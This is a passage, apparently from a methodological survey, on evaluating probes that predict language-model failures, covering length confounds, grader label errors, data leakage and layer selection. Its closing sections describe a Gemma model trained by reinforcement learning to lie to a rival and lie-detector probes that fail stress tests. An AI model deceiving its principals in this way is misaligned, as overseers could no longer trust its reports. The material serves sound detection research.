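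The easiest test is to score length itself as a failure predictor. In the example, length scores 0.725 and the real predictor scores 0.675, so the predictor's score is no evidence of skill beyond length. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, recommends reporting this baseline beside every new signal. Some signals predict failure only because they track length. Counting hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted whether Qwen3-8B solved maths problems with an AUROC of 0.807, but this fell to 0.474 once Althoubi removed the part explained by length.

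Long responses can actually be worse, so a high length baseline doesn't prove that the grader is biased. Althoubi graded answers by exact match, which doesn't depend on the length of the reasoning, and length still reached an AUROC of 0.965 on one set of competition problems. Harder problems led to longer solutions and more mistakes. On multiple-choice questions, where length varied less, the AUROC was between 0.521 and 0.798. Even exact match introduced some length bias there, because it marked unreadable answers wrong and those answers tended to be long. Putting them in the separate "unusable" class, as the specimen definition does, avoids this. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that, on one dataset, one model's hallucination rate rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of its responses to 0.85 in the longest fifth.

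The evaluator can remove length from the comparison by scoring short and long answers separately. In the example, the length-only predictor scores 0.5 in both groups. The real predictor scores 0.85 on short answers and 0.62 on long ones, which also suggests that the bad labels are among the long answers. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) matches hallucinated and sound answers within narrow length bands. After matching, a length-only classifier scored between 0.500 and 0.530 for all eight combinations of model and dataset. Matching also discards any real information that length carries about hallucination, so the evaluator should report the unmatched score too.

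### Regrading with a different kind of grader

A second set of labels can show whether a result depends on the grader. The failure scores stay the same, so the evaluator only has to grade the answers again. If the example's evaluator used the judge described earlier, which catches 95% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 4% of correct ones regardless of length, the real predictor would score 0.80 and the length-only predictor 0.50.

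*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) trained its detectors on labels from GPT-5 mini, then used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to relabel the test answers. Every method's average score fell by 0.013 to 0.024, and the best method stayed the best, scoring 0.897 under the first judge and 0.879 under the second. This is reassuring, but two judge models may share a bias, such as one toward confident prose. Where a parser or test program can check the answers, it provides a stronger comparison.

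The second grader also shouldn't resemble the predictor. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that detectors built on language models scored much higher against test labels written by a language model than against human-checked labels.

The evaluator should choose the graders before seeing any AUROC. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested the effect of picking the most favourable grader for each method. Answer length then ranked among the top three methods in 56% of cases, compared with 31% when results were averaged over several judges. For the lowest token probability, the share rose from 12.5% to 50%. They recommend computing the AUROC separately under several judges with different prompts and averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the score could reach 0.04, and using four roughly halved it.

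### Comparing rankings on human labels

Human labels on a random subset are the best way to settle a disagreement between graders. A subset of 200 of the hypothetical model's answers would contain about 44 wrong ones, so an AUROC of 0.85 measured on it would have a standard error of about 0.04. A subset of this size is large enough to separate the real predictor from the length-only one, but too small to choose between predictors with true AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.82.

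The evaluator can use the same subset to test whether the grader's errors are random for a given predictor. The evaluator takes only the answers that people marked correct and computes the failure score's AUROC for separating those the grader failed from those it passed. An AUROC near 0.5 is consistent with random errors, so the evaluator can use the formula to correct the measured score. In the example, the real predictor would get 0.5 on this test and the length-only one 0.85. If the subset contains enough missed failures, the evaluator should run the same test on the answers that people marked wrong.

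## How label errors corrupt probe training

Label errors distort a probe's score when they are in the test set, and change the probe itself when they are in the training set. More data can make up for random errors in the training labels, which weaken the signal the probe learns from. It doesn't help with systematic errors, which train the probe partly to predict the grader's mistakes.

### Random errors shrink the learned vector

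For the mean-difference probe, let F be the average activation of all real failures and S that of all real successes. If the label errors are random, the false failures average S and the missed failures average F. The recorded failures then average (1 − α)F + αS, the recorded successes average (1 − β)S + βF, and the difference is

w = (1 − α − β)(F − S)

This is the true vector multiplied by the same factor that shrinks a predictor's AUROC margin over chance, so its direction stays the same. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) derives the equivalent result for a close relative of this probe when every label flips with the same probability ρ. The factor in that case is 1 − 2ρ.

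A shorter vector would rank responses just as well if the evaluator knew it exactly, but the evaluator has to estimate it from averages over a limited number of examples. The sampling error in those averages stays about the same size when the signal shrinks. If the signal halves, the sampling error has to halve to compensate, which takes four times as many examples. In general, the number of examples needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α − β)². With β at 0, this factor is 1.2 when α is 9.5% and 4.7 when α is 54%.

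The stronger model has about 98 recorded failures, of which 45 are real. By this formula, training a probe on all 98 is only as useful as training it on about 21 correctly labelled failures, so a probe trained on just the 45 real ones should do better.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove an error bound with the same square law for a wider class of methods. But their noise rates are flip rates, and their bound covers the overall error rate, to which a rare class contributes little. For the stronger model, where wrong keys flip 3% of the successes, their factor would be only 1.06, which badly understates the damage to a probe that has to find the failures.

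### Systematic errors turn it

Now suppose that the false failures differ from other successes. Let E be their average activation, and let S be the average of the successes that kept their label. If there are no missed failures,

w = (1 − α)(F − S) + α(E − S)

If the label errors are random, E equals S and the second term vanishes. Otherwise, the second term points towards whatever the false failures have in common, and a larger training set only makes the estimate of that term more precise.

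The length-biased grader in the earlier example rejected 400 of 700 long correct answers, so half of its 800 recorded failures were false. Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first is 4 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, and the second is 4 for a long answer and 0 for a short one.

| Labels | Average recorded failure | Average recorded success | Learned vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
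| True labels | (4, 2) | (0, 2) | (4, 0) |
| 400 random false failures | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| 400 false failures, all long | (2, 3) | (0, 1.2) | (2, 1.8) |

The random errors halve the magnitude of the probe's vector. The systematic errors also turn it 42 degrees towards answer length. A long correct answer now scores 7.2, almost as high as a short wrong answer at 8. With any realistic scatter in the activations, the probe would often rank these two answers in the wrong order.

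The test won't reveal this if the same grader labels it. On that grader's labels, the turned probe has an AUROC of 0.925 and the probe with the true direction has 0.75, so the evaluator would keep the turned probe even though it is worse.

### What changes for logistic regression

Even random label errors distort the probabilities that logistic regression estimates. With the judge that catches 95% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 4% of correct ones, an answer with a true failure probability of p has a recorded failure probability of 0.91p + 0.04, by a formula from Natarajan and colleagues. A probe that fits the recorded labels perfectly would therefore assign a failure probability of about 5% to an answer with a 1% chance of being wrong.

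Label errors can also move a probe's threshold. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, study linear discriminant analysis, which is like the mean-difference probe but also accounts for scatter. In their example, one class is nine times as common as the other and 30% of the training labels flip at random. The best possible classifier has an error rate of 7.0%. They prove that linear discriminant analysis stays above the best rate however much data it gets, unless the classes are equally common. Working through their example with unlimited data gives an error rate of 8.6%. The direction is still correct, but the threshold has moved so far that the classifier catches only about 15% of the rare class, compared with 46% for the best one. An evaluator can repair this kind of damage by choosing the threshold on a small set of checked labels.

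Label errors can also keep logistic regression from finding the direction, because it doesn't give every example the same influence. During training, each example changes the weights in proportion to the gap between its label and the predicted probability. Suppose a clearly correct answer has a predicted failure probability of 0.02. Mislabeling it "failure" widens the gap from 0.02 to 0.98, so the example changes the weights 49 times as much as it would with the correct label.

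Van Rooyen and colleagues use a dataset from earlier work on which random label flips at any rate, however small, reduce logistic regression and similar methods to chance. In their simulation with 800 training examples, a support vector machine (a close relative of logistic regression) misclassified 15% of the test examples when 10% of labels were flipped and 42% when 40% were flipped. The mean-difference classifier made no errors in either case. The example is contrived, because the dataset has only three distinct points and the classifiers have no constant b. Adding a constant makes the problem trivial, so the example shows that label noise can do this much damage but doesn't predict how much it will do to ordinary probes.

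The usual danger is that a probe memorises the wrong labels. A probe with more weights than training examples, like Di Cicco's, can do this by relying on accidental features of the mislabelled responses. A strong penalty on large weights prevents this. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that as the penalty grows, the direction found by logistic regression approaches that of the mean-difference classifier.

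Despite that protection, the mean difference can be less accurate when labels are clean, because it ignores scatter. On one of their real datasets, the mean-difference classifier misclassified 19% of examples with clean labels, while the support vector machine misclassified 5%. With 20% of labels flipped, the error rates were 19% and 21%, respectively. It seems sensible to train both kinds of probe and compare them on checked labels.

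Least squares is a possible compromise, because it accounts for scatter and random label flips only rescale its weights. *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness Against Label Noise* (2022), which analyses linear classifiers on frozen representations, gives the weights as a fixed matrix times the list of labels. The weights are therefore the sum of what the true labels would give and what the errors add. Systematic errors still bias them.

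### TRIVIA+: four kinds of wrong label

TRIVIA+, a benchmark from 2026, lets researchers directly compare realistic and random label errors. It contains 3,224 answers that language models gave to questions about a supplied text. Of these, 1,123 count as hallucinations, meaning they contain something the text doesn't support.

Annotators labelled each answer sentence by sentence, and the strictest sentence label became the label for the whole answer. In the first round, two annotators labelled each answer. If they disagreed, two more joined, and if there was still no clear majority, another two did. The team then dropped the least accurate of its 18 annotators and had three people label each of the remaining answers, about two thirds of the data. After training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. If errors were independent and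 there were two possible labels, two who agreed would be right 92% of the time, so the annotators probably shared some mistakes.

The team also released four sets of deliberately noisy labels:

- the verdicts of a judge model, which is right 74.9% of the time
- "dissenting worker" labels, which bring back the overruled labels of one or more chosen annotators
- "dissenting label" labels, which bring back overruled labels at random from all annotators
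- random flips

The last three sets each have 15% wrong labels. To measure the effect on training, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as a hallucination detector on each set and tested it on the human-verified labels. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-verified | 0.663 | 0.727 |
| Judge model | 0.643 | 0.701 |
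| Dissenting worker | 0.638 | 0.698 |
| Dissenting label | 0.632 | 0.684 |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 0.732 |

Every kind of noise lowered F1 by 0.02 to 0.03, and the team saw no significant difference between the realistic errors and the random flips. These effects are small, but the experiment may understate them. The team set each detector's threshold to maximise F1 on the test set, which hides any damage to the threshold. Label noise also could not lower the fine-tuned detector's score much, since a judge model with no training scored 0.694.

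Noise in the test labels had much larger effects. A judge model with three example answers in its prompt had an F1 of 0.692 on the human-verified labels but 0.929 on the judge-made ones. A judge with an automatically improved prompt went from 0.670 to 0.912. The fine-tuned detector, which is not a prompted judge, rose only from 0.663 to 0.708. Judge-made labels would therefore have put the two prompted judges far ahead of a detector that is nearly as good. Random flips in the test labels lowered every detector's F1 by 0.04 to 0.09, while the dissenting-worker labels changed no detector's F1 by more than 0.014.

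### Experiments on probes

None of the TRIVIA+ detectors is a linear probe, and there is very little direct evidence on probes. The main source is *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), in which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained probes on 113 two-class datasets, using Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text. In one experiment, they randomly flipped a share of the training labels, at 11 levels from 0 to 50%, and tested the probes on unflipped labels.

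The study compared ordinary logistic regression with probes built on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero. The autoencoder probes gave no meaningful improvement at any noise level. The results appear only as charts, mostly of the difference between the two methods, so there is no number to test the sample-size factor against. The labels also recorded facts such as whether a headline had run on the front page, not whether a model had answered correctly.

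The same paper's more informative case uses natural errors in CoLA, a set of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the vote contradicted 25% of the recorded labels. An earlier check with native speakers had found 13% disagreement, so some of the votes may be wrong too. Judged by the votes, a logistic regression probe trained on the recorded labels was about as accurate as the labels themselves. On the sentences where label and vote disagreed, it did worse than both autoencoder classifiers. The probe had apparently learned many of the labeling errors along with the grammar.

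Experiments with fine-tuned text classifiers give some further evidence that random flips can be a mild test. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022) reports that the accuracy of the language model BERT fell by only about 10% when 70% of the training labels were replaced at random with wrong ones. With 50% noise from weak supervision (cheap automatic labelling), accuracy fell by up to 35% on a Hausa dataset. The 70% result must come from a task with more than two classes, because a two-class classifier trained on mostly wrong labels would learn the opposite answers. TRIVIA+ showed no such contrast between random and real errors, but its noise rates were much lower. An evaluator testing how a probe copes with label errors should therefore train it on labels with a real grader's errors as well as on labels with random flips.

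### Injected errors and natural ones

One way to avoid label errors is to create the failures on purpose. HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, contains wrong answers that GPT-3.5 wrote on request, so their labels are almost guaranteed to be correct. The fine-tuned detector in TRIVIA+ reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, but no detector reached 0.70 on any of three benchmarks of errors that models had made without being asked to.

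The benchmarks differ in other ways, but a detector can do well on injected errors just by detecting signs of how they were injected. Kantamneni and colleagues found a clear example in a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, where the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A probe that read the last token had learned to respond mainly to punctuation.

A failure predictor should therefore learn from the model's own mistakes where possible. If natural failures are too rare and the evaluator adds injected ones to the training set, the test set should still contain only natural ones.

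### Repairing the training labels

As long as there are more responses to label, one label on each of three responses is often better for training than three labels on one. Suppose annotators are right 77% of the time, their errors are random and independent, and the classes are equally common. A single label is then worth (1 − 2 × 0.23)², or 0.29, of a clean label. The majority of three labels is right 87% of the time and worth 0.53, which is only 0.18 per label. Repeated labels are more useful for test data, where each mistake directly distorts the score. Adding annotators only after a disagreement, as TRIVIA+ does, is a good way to save effort there.

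Dropping doubtful responses is quick but can introduce its own bias. In the length example, suppose a second, accurate grader disagrees with the first on exactly the 400 long correct answers, and the evaluator drops them. The remaining successes are mostly short, so the learned vector is (4, 0.8), still tilted 11 degrees towards length. Relabelling the 400 answers would give the true vector, (4, 0).

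Confident learning looks for wrong labels using the predictions of the classifier itself:

1. Split the training data into parts, and score each part with a probe trained on the others.
2. Find the average predicted failure probability of the recorded failures, and the average predicted success probability of the recorded successes.
3. Flag a recorded failure if its predicted success probability is above the average for recorded successes, and do the reverse for recorded successes.

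If the predicted success probability averages 0.9 across recorded successes, a recorded failure with a predicted success probability of 0.95 is flagged. The CoLA probe suggests this can work. "Susan hopes herself to sleep" was one of the sentences labelled grammatical that it most confidently classified as ungrammatical. But the probe also missed many label errors because it had learned to repeat them. In the length example, a probe trained on the biased labels would give long correct answers high failure scores, reproducing the grader's mistakes.

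A worse problem for failure prediction is that the probe cannot distinguish mislabelled successes from self-consistent errors that leave no sign of doubt in the activations. Automatic relabelling would mark these errors as successes, and if it extended to the test set, the probe's score would rise because the failures it misses would no longer count as failures. The flags are useful for deciding which responses a person should read first.

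A corrected loss compensates for label errors without relabelling any examples. Natarajan and colleagues construct one whose average over the random label errors equals the loss on the true labels. For logistic regression, this means changing the values of y in the usual loss. With the judge's error rates of 5% and 4%, recorded failures get y = 0.96/0.91, or 1.055, instead of 1, and recorded successes get y = −0.04/0.91, or −0.044, instead of 0. These adjustments cancel the average effect of the errors. When a probe has more weights than examples, the corrected loss can fall without limit, so it needs a strong penalty on the weights.

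The method reached 98.5% accuracy on an artificial two-dimensional dataset after 40% of the labels had been flipped. On a real breast cancer dataset, its accuracy was only 68 to 70%, while always guessing the larger class would have scored 71%. The method also assumes a single error rate for each class, so it can't correct for a grader that penalises length. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* tested other methods for handling noise and found that the best of them added less than 4% under injected errors and less than 1.5% under weak supervision. Some runs did worse than plain training. Correcting the labels themselves looks more worthwhile than using any of these methods.

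### Spending a fixed labelling budget

The number of weak labels worth one correct label depends on the budget. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3 8B first on weak labels from a much smaller model and then on correct labels, varying the proportion of each. They assumed a weak label costs a tenth as much as a correct one. The table gives average results on three question sets.

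| Budget, in correct labels | Best accuracy | Weak share of the labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 60% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

At a budget of 257, making 90% of the labels weak splits the money about evenly between weak and correct labels. Once the budget buys enough correct labels to train on alone, weak ones add nothing. A linear probe probably reaches that point at a much smaller budget than a fine-tuned model, since the probes in *No Answer Needed* did well with 160 questions.

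For a probe, the evaluator should first check the test set labels for every recorded failure and a random sample of the successes. These checks also show whether the grader's errors are random. If they are systematic, the evaluator should correct the training labels next, because adding more data is no substitute for correcting them.

If the errors are random and few failures are missed, the choice is between reviewing the recorded failures and collecting more. By the sample-size factor, n unreviewed failures are worth n(1 − α)² clean ones. After a review they are worth n(1 − α), so the review adds α(1 − α) for each recorded failure. Collecting one more without reviewing it adds (1 − α)². Reviewing is therefore the better choice when

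α / (1 − α) > cost of one review / cost of one more recorded failure

Suppose a review takes five minutes and a new question takes one minute to produce. The hypothetical model has a recorded failure about every 4 questions, and the stronger model about every 18. If 3% of the questions have wrong keys, the left side is 0.11 and the right side is 1.2 for the hypothetical model, so time is better spent producing more questions. For the stronger model, the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 0.27, so time is better spent on review.

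The next table shows what 20 hours would achieve on a training set of 1,440 answers, which is 80% of the answers the model attempted. Values are given as the equivalent number of clean failures.

| | Hypothetical model | Stronger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training labels as they are | 289 | 17 |
| 20 hours on new questions, without review | 531 | 30 |
| 20 hours on review | 309 | 52 |

For the stronger model, reviewing all 78 recorded failures in the training set takes only 6.5 hours. The figure of 52 assumes that the remaining time is spent on about 640 new questions and on reviewing the failures recorded among them. For the hypothetical model, 289 clean failures may already be plenty for a linear probe, and most of the 20 hours would be better spent on the test labels.

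## Testing what the probe has learned

Even when every label is correct, a probe can score well by detecting something that merely accompanies failure, such as a topic, a question it has already seen, or the model's confidence in its answer. The evaluator can rule out many of these explanations when choosing the training and test data, and measure the effect of others by scoring a simpler predictor on the same test.

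### Splitting by question

If a suite has several responses per question, all the responses to a question should go on the same side of the train-test split. If an evaluator samples ten responses to each question and randomly assigns 75% of all responses to training and the rest to testing, about 94% of the questions will have responses on both sides. The probe can then learn which questions the model tends to fail and recognise them in the test. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) splits by question for this reason, and notes that the released code of an earlier detector splits by response. It also reports the AUROC among responses to the same question, where recognising the question doesn't help.

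Sometimes a group has to include several questions. The dataset ScientistQA, for example, has several questions about each scientist. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports that, for a Mistral model, a small neural-network probe had an AUROC of 0.681 when all the questions about a person stayed together and 0.867 when they didn't. Another probe rose only from 0.824 to 0.846, so this kind of leakage can also change which probe looks better. SimpleQA's many questions about Colombian municipalities would also need to be kept together.

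Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. Under a random split, the probe tended to give each test example the label of its near-copy in the training set, and its accuracy at one layer was 0.244. Keeping both members of a pair on the same side of the split raised it to 0.56. Leakage had the opposite effect in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), where the test set contained mirror images of training examples. Splitting by pair reduced the probe's accuracy from 84.5% to between 56.5% and 61.5%. The paper's remedy is to count the pairs that appear on both sides of the split, which should be zero. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* runs this check in its code, after leakage inflated its author's earlier results.

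The effect is sometimes small. For five models in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), keeping variants of the same problem together changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. But an evaluator can't know the size of the effect in advance, and grouping the data takes almost no effort.

### Choosing the layer without the test labels

An evaluator can train a probe on each layer of a 36-layer model, but the best of the 36 test scores is probably partly due to luck. Suppose that no layer carries any information about failure and that the layers' scores are independent. With 80 wrong and 280 correct answers in the test set, as in the hypothetical suite, the best layer would still have an expected AUROC of about 0.58. With the stronger model's nine wrong answers, it would be about 0.71. In practice, neighbouring layers have similar scores, so the inflation would be smaller.

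The usual solution is to divide the questions into three parts. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) trained probes on 200 trials, used another 200 to choose the layer, retrained the chosen probe on all 400, and reported its results on a final 200. The chosen layer varied between repetitions for 10 of their 16 models, so a single "best layer" may mean little. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) avoided the choice by averaging results over all layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth.

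### Having enough failures

Ravulapalli and colleagues used a task in which a model reads eight pairs of words, then 64 random tokens, and must name the partner of one word. They wanted to measure how often a probe could recover the right partner when the model named a wrong one, so only the model's failures counted. Before running the experiment, they set a minimum of 30 expected failures. With 30 failures, a proportion near 50% has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

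Qwen2.5-14B answered 97.9% of trials correctly, so a 200-trial test fold had about 4 wrong answers. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct had about 11. Ravulapalli and colleagues reported no proportion for either model. The standard error of a proportion based on four wrong answers would have been 25 percentage points.

They did report AUROCs for all 16 models, because an AUROC uses all 200 trials. But if the true AUROC is 0.85, an estimate from a test with four failures has a standard error of about 0.12, compared with 0.03 for the hypothetical suite's 80 failures. The minimum should therefore apply to AUROCs as well.

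The analysis excludes the two strongest models, and the effect may be strongest in them, because among the other 14 the probe recovered the right word more often in models that were better at the task. Including Qwen2.5-14B would have required about 1,430 test trials or a harder version of the task.

### Balancing topics and formats

Suppose half of the hypothetical suite's 1,800 attempted questions are about obscure people and half are simple arithmetic, and 360 of the 400 wrong answers are about the people. A predictor that uses only the topic then has an AUROC of 0.76. The evaluator can prevent this by choosing questions so that each topic and answer format makes up the same share of failures as of successes. The evaluator can also score each topic separately, as with short and long answers, so that the topic-only predictor gets 0.5 within each. If balancing changes the overall failure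 rate, the evaluator should recalibrate the probe's probabilities on data with the natural failure rate.

Prompt format can also reveal the label. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from models that were either acting as ordinary assistants or playing characters such as a flat-earther. Every true response followed the assistant prompt and every false one followed a character prompt, so the prompt alone predicted the label. For a fairer test, they placed both kinds of response after the character prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of one earlier lie detector then fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and that of another fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

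Nobody can balance every property of a question, so the evaluator should also score predictors that have no access to the activations. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) propose a way to estimate how much of a detector's performance comes from the question alone, and conclude that existing methods rely heavily on the question.

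### A large test on reasoning traces

The study by Subhnil and colleagues applies most of these precautions on a large scale. The team gave 35,854 hard maths problems to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models attempted almost every problem four times, producing 144,000 reasoning traces per model size. A trace is the reasoning written in one attempt. The team trained a probe, in this case a small transformer, to use the activations at successive steps of a trace to predict whether the final answer was correct.

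For comparison, they trained a classifier on eleven surface features of the text, such as the number of sentences, the position of the final answer, and how often the model checked its work or backtracked. They decided in advance to conclude that the probe used information in the activations only if it beat the best such baseline by at least 0.05.

| | 4B model | 8B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe's AUROC | 0.81 | 0.81 |
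| Best text classifier's AUROC | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Logistic regression on the same text features | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The probe's lead over the best text classifier was about 0.035 at both sizes, clearly above zero but below the required margin. Against logistic regression alone, the probe would have passed at both sizes (by 0.059 and 0.071), so a weak baseline can make a probe look better than it is. Still, giving the probe's score to the text classifier raised that classifier's AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041.

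A simple baseline did even better on a harder task, finding the step where a trace went irretrievably wrong. The baseline always predicted a step at a fixed fraction of the trace's length, and it came within two steps of the right one 46.9% of the time. A probe trained for the task on the 4B model averaged 46.3% and didn't beat the baseline in any of ten runs.

### Three kinds of failure under one label

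To see what the label "wrong" was hiding, Subhnil and colleagues went back to each wrong trace, restarted the model from points along it, usually eight times per point, and counted how often it reached the correct answer. They treated a point as unrecoverable if the success rate was at most 10% there and at every later point they tested. This gives three kinds of failure:

- In a capability gap, the problem is unrecoverable from the start.
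- In a near miss, the trace is still recoverable at the last point tested.
- In what the paper calls a PIT, the trace starts out recoverable but becomes unrecoverable partway through.

They counted a failure as missed if the probe gave the answer at least a 50% chance of being correct.

| Kind of failure | Share of wrong traces, 4B | Share, 8B | Missed by the probe, 4B | Missed, 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
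| Capability gap | 56% | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| PIT | 39% | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 5% | 9% | 49% | 47% |

All the miss rates are high partly because more than 80% of the traces were correct, so few predictions fell below 50%. Still, the probe was best at catching the rarest kind of failure. It missed most capability gaps, which the overall AUROC does not show, so it would be of limited use in a system that sends problems the model can't solve to a stronger model.

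The order of the miss rates depends partly on how the probe is trained. A second probe used activations from the same layers but was trained on the restart success rates of the wrong traces. On the 8B model, the original probe gave a PIT a higher predicted chance of being correct than a near miss in 76% of comparisons, while the second probe did so in 40%. Their training also differed in other ways, so the change of labels may not be the only cause.

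### What a leaky split and wrong labels changed

Subhnil and colleagues repeated the analysis after splitting the traces at random instead of by problem. Although 97.6% of the validation traces then shared a problem with a training trace, the AUROC rose only from 0.814 to 0.817 for the 4B model and from 0.809 to 0.817 for the 8B model. The change had a much larger effect on the comparison between PITs and near misses. After adjusting for trace length, problem difficulty and two other variables, the 4B probe's miss rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for PITs than for near misses under the split by problem, and 8.5 points higher under the split by trace. The team had set 8 points in advance as the smallest gap that would count, so the leaky split would have reversed their conclusion.

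They also found correct answers that the grader had marked wrong. Some answers said "true" or "false" where the key said "yes" or "no", and some true-or-false questions had a letter as their key. Correcting these labels hardly affected the main results:

- The AUROC rose by at most 0.004.
- The share of each kind of failure changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.
- The largest change was in the 8B probe's miss rate for capability gaps, which fell from 79.7% to 77.9%.

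The same errors mattered much more for a classifier meant to distinguish capability gaps from PITs. The classifier used one wrong trace per problem, and the team again compared it with predictors that had no access to the activations. For the 8B model, 20.3% of these "wrong" traces were not verified failures. The team removed the affected problems and, for the 4B model, also removed problems whose trace was of a different kind from the problem's label.

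| | Classifier's AUROC | Best baseline's AUROC | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B, original labels | 0.667 | 0.618 | 0.049 |
| 4B, defective items removed | 0.643 | 0.578 | 0.065 |
| 8B, original labels | 0.721 | 0.666 | 0.055 |
| 8B, defective items removed | 0.700 | 0.617 | 0.083 |

Both scores fell, but the baseline's fell further, so the classifier's lead grew. At 4B this carried it past the required 0.05.

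Subhnil and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the wording of a question helped the baselines identify grading errors. If a grader rejects a correct "true" every time, the problem is labelled a capability gap, and a predictor that reads the question can learn that true-or-false questions tend to get that label. The other is that the removed problems included real capability gaps that were easy to recognise from the question. About 65% of the problems removed at 8B were labelled capability gaps. The analysis can't separate the two explanations, so the larger lead isn't necessarily the more accurate one.

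Label errors can therefore have a small effect on the headline AUROC but a larger effect on other results. After correcting labels, the evaluator should recompute every comparison the report relies on.

### When correctness and the model's own judgement conflict

A model usually endorses its correct answers more often than its wrong ones. A probe trained on correctness labels may therefore learn to predict whether the model would endorse the answer. Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the second is 2 if the model endorses the answer and −2 if it rejects it. If the model endorses 80% of its correct answers and rejects 80% of its wrong ones, the mean-difference recipe gives the vector (−2, −2.4) and these failure scores (before centring and scaling):

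| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | −6.8 | 2.8 |
| Wrong answer | −2.8 | 6.8 |

The probe's AUROC over all answers is 0.96. But on the answers where correctness and self-judgement conflict, its AUROC is 0, because it gives every correct answer a higher failure score than every incorrect one.

Lu tested real models with the same four-cell design. Four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, answered maths problems and questions about which actor played a film character. The procedure was:

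1. Sample eight answers per question, and keep the question if at least one is correct and at least one is wrong.
2. Pick one correct and one wrong answer at random, and store the activation at the last token of each.
3. In a separate turn, ask the model whether it believes each answer is correct.
4. Keep the pair only if the model gives "Yes" a probability of at least 70% or at most 30% for both answers.
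5. Sort the answers into the four cells.

Lu then trained a mean-difference probe on one subject, using only the correctness labels, and tested it on the conflict cases from the other subject. In all eight combinations of model and direction, the probe tended to rate wrong answers that the model endorsed as more likely to be correct than correct answers that the model rejected, with AUROCs of 0.126 to 0.433 for predicting failure.

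Lu also tried to isolate correctness by computing the difference between correct and wrong answers separately for endorsed and rejected answers, then averaging the two differences so that all four cells had equal weight. The resulting direction ranked the conflict cases by correctness better than chance in only one of eight combinations, even on new questions from the same subject. The equivalent direction for self-judgement beat chance in all eight, with AUROCs of 0.649 to 0.915. In the transfer tests between subjects, self-judgement kept its advantage after Lu adjusted for response length and probability.

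These results don't show how often an ordinary probe would be misled, because the answers were strictly selected. For Qwen2.5-7B, 17,856 film questions yielded 912 pairs. Between 25% and 45% of the selected answers were conflict cases, but we can infer little from this about the share in a normal set of responses. The results also cover only models with at most 14 billion parameters. Lu tested only directions computed from averages, so a more flexible probe might separate correctness from self-judgement better.

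### Truth and the prescribed answer

In Lu's data, correctness and self-judgement only tend to agree. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a case where two labels agree on every training example. In a game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and flip for a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations to detect the truth could equally be detecting the prescribed answer.

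In rival conversations, the labels for the truth and for the prescribed answer are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for the two add up to 1. Jayabahu trained a Gemma-2-9B model by reinforcement learning until it lied to the rival every time. A probe trained on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in rival conversations, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, using the same layer, scored 1.000, so the 0.006 doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth.

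The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so some of the improvement could come from the extra data. And because the prompt contains the secret bit, the probe may be detecting a copy of the prompt rather than anything the model computed.

Ordinary validation can't detect the ambiguity. Jayabahu tested two probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one trained on the prompt being tested and one on a different prompt. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations their AUROCs for the truth were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively.

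### Including cases where the labels disagree

The evaluator should list the other properties the probe might plausibly have learned instead of the intended label, and include test cases in which each property gives a different answer from the label. Von Klinski and colleagues built three test sets of this kind. In the first, the true answer was less probable than the false one; in the second, it contradicted a belief held by the character; and in the third, it broke a formatting instruction. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the tests, and all but one probe scored below chance on the formatting test.

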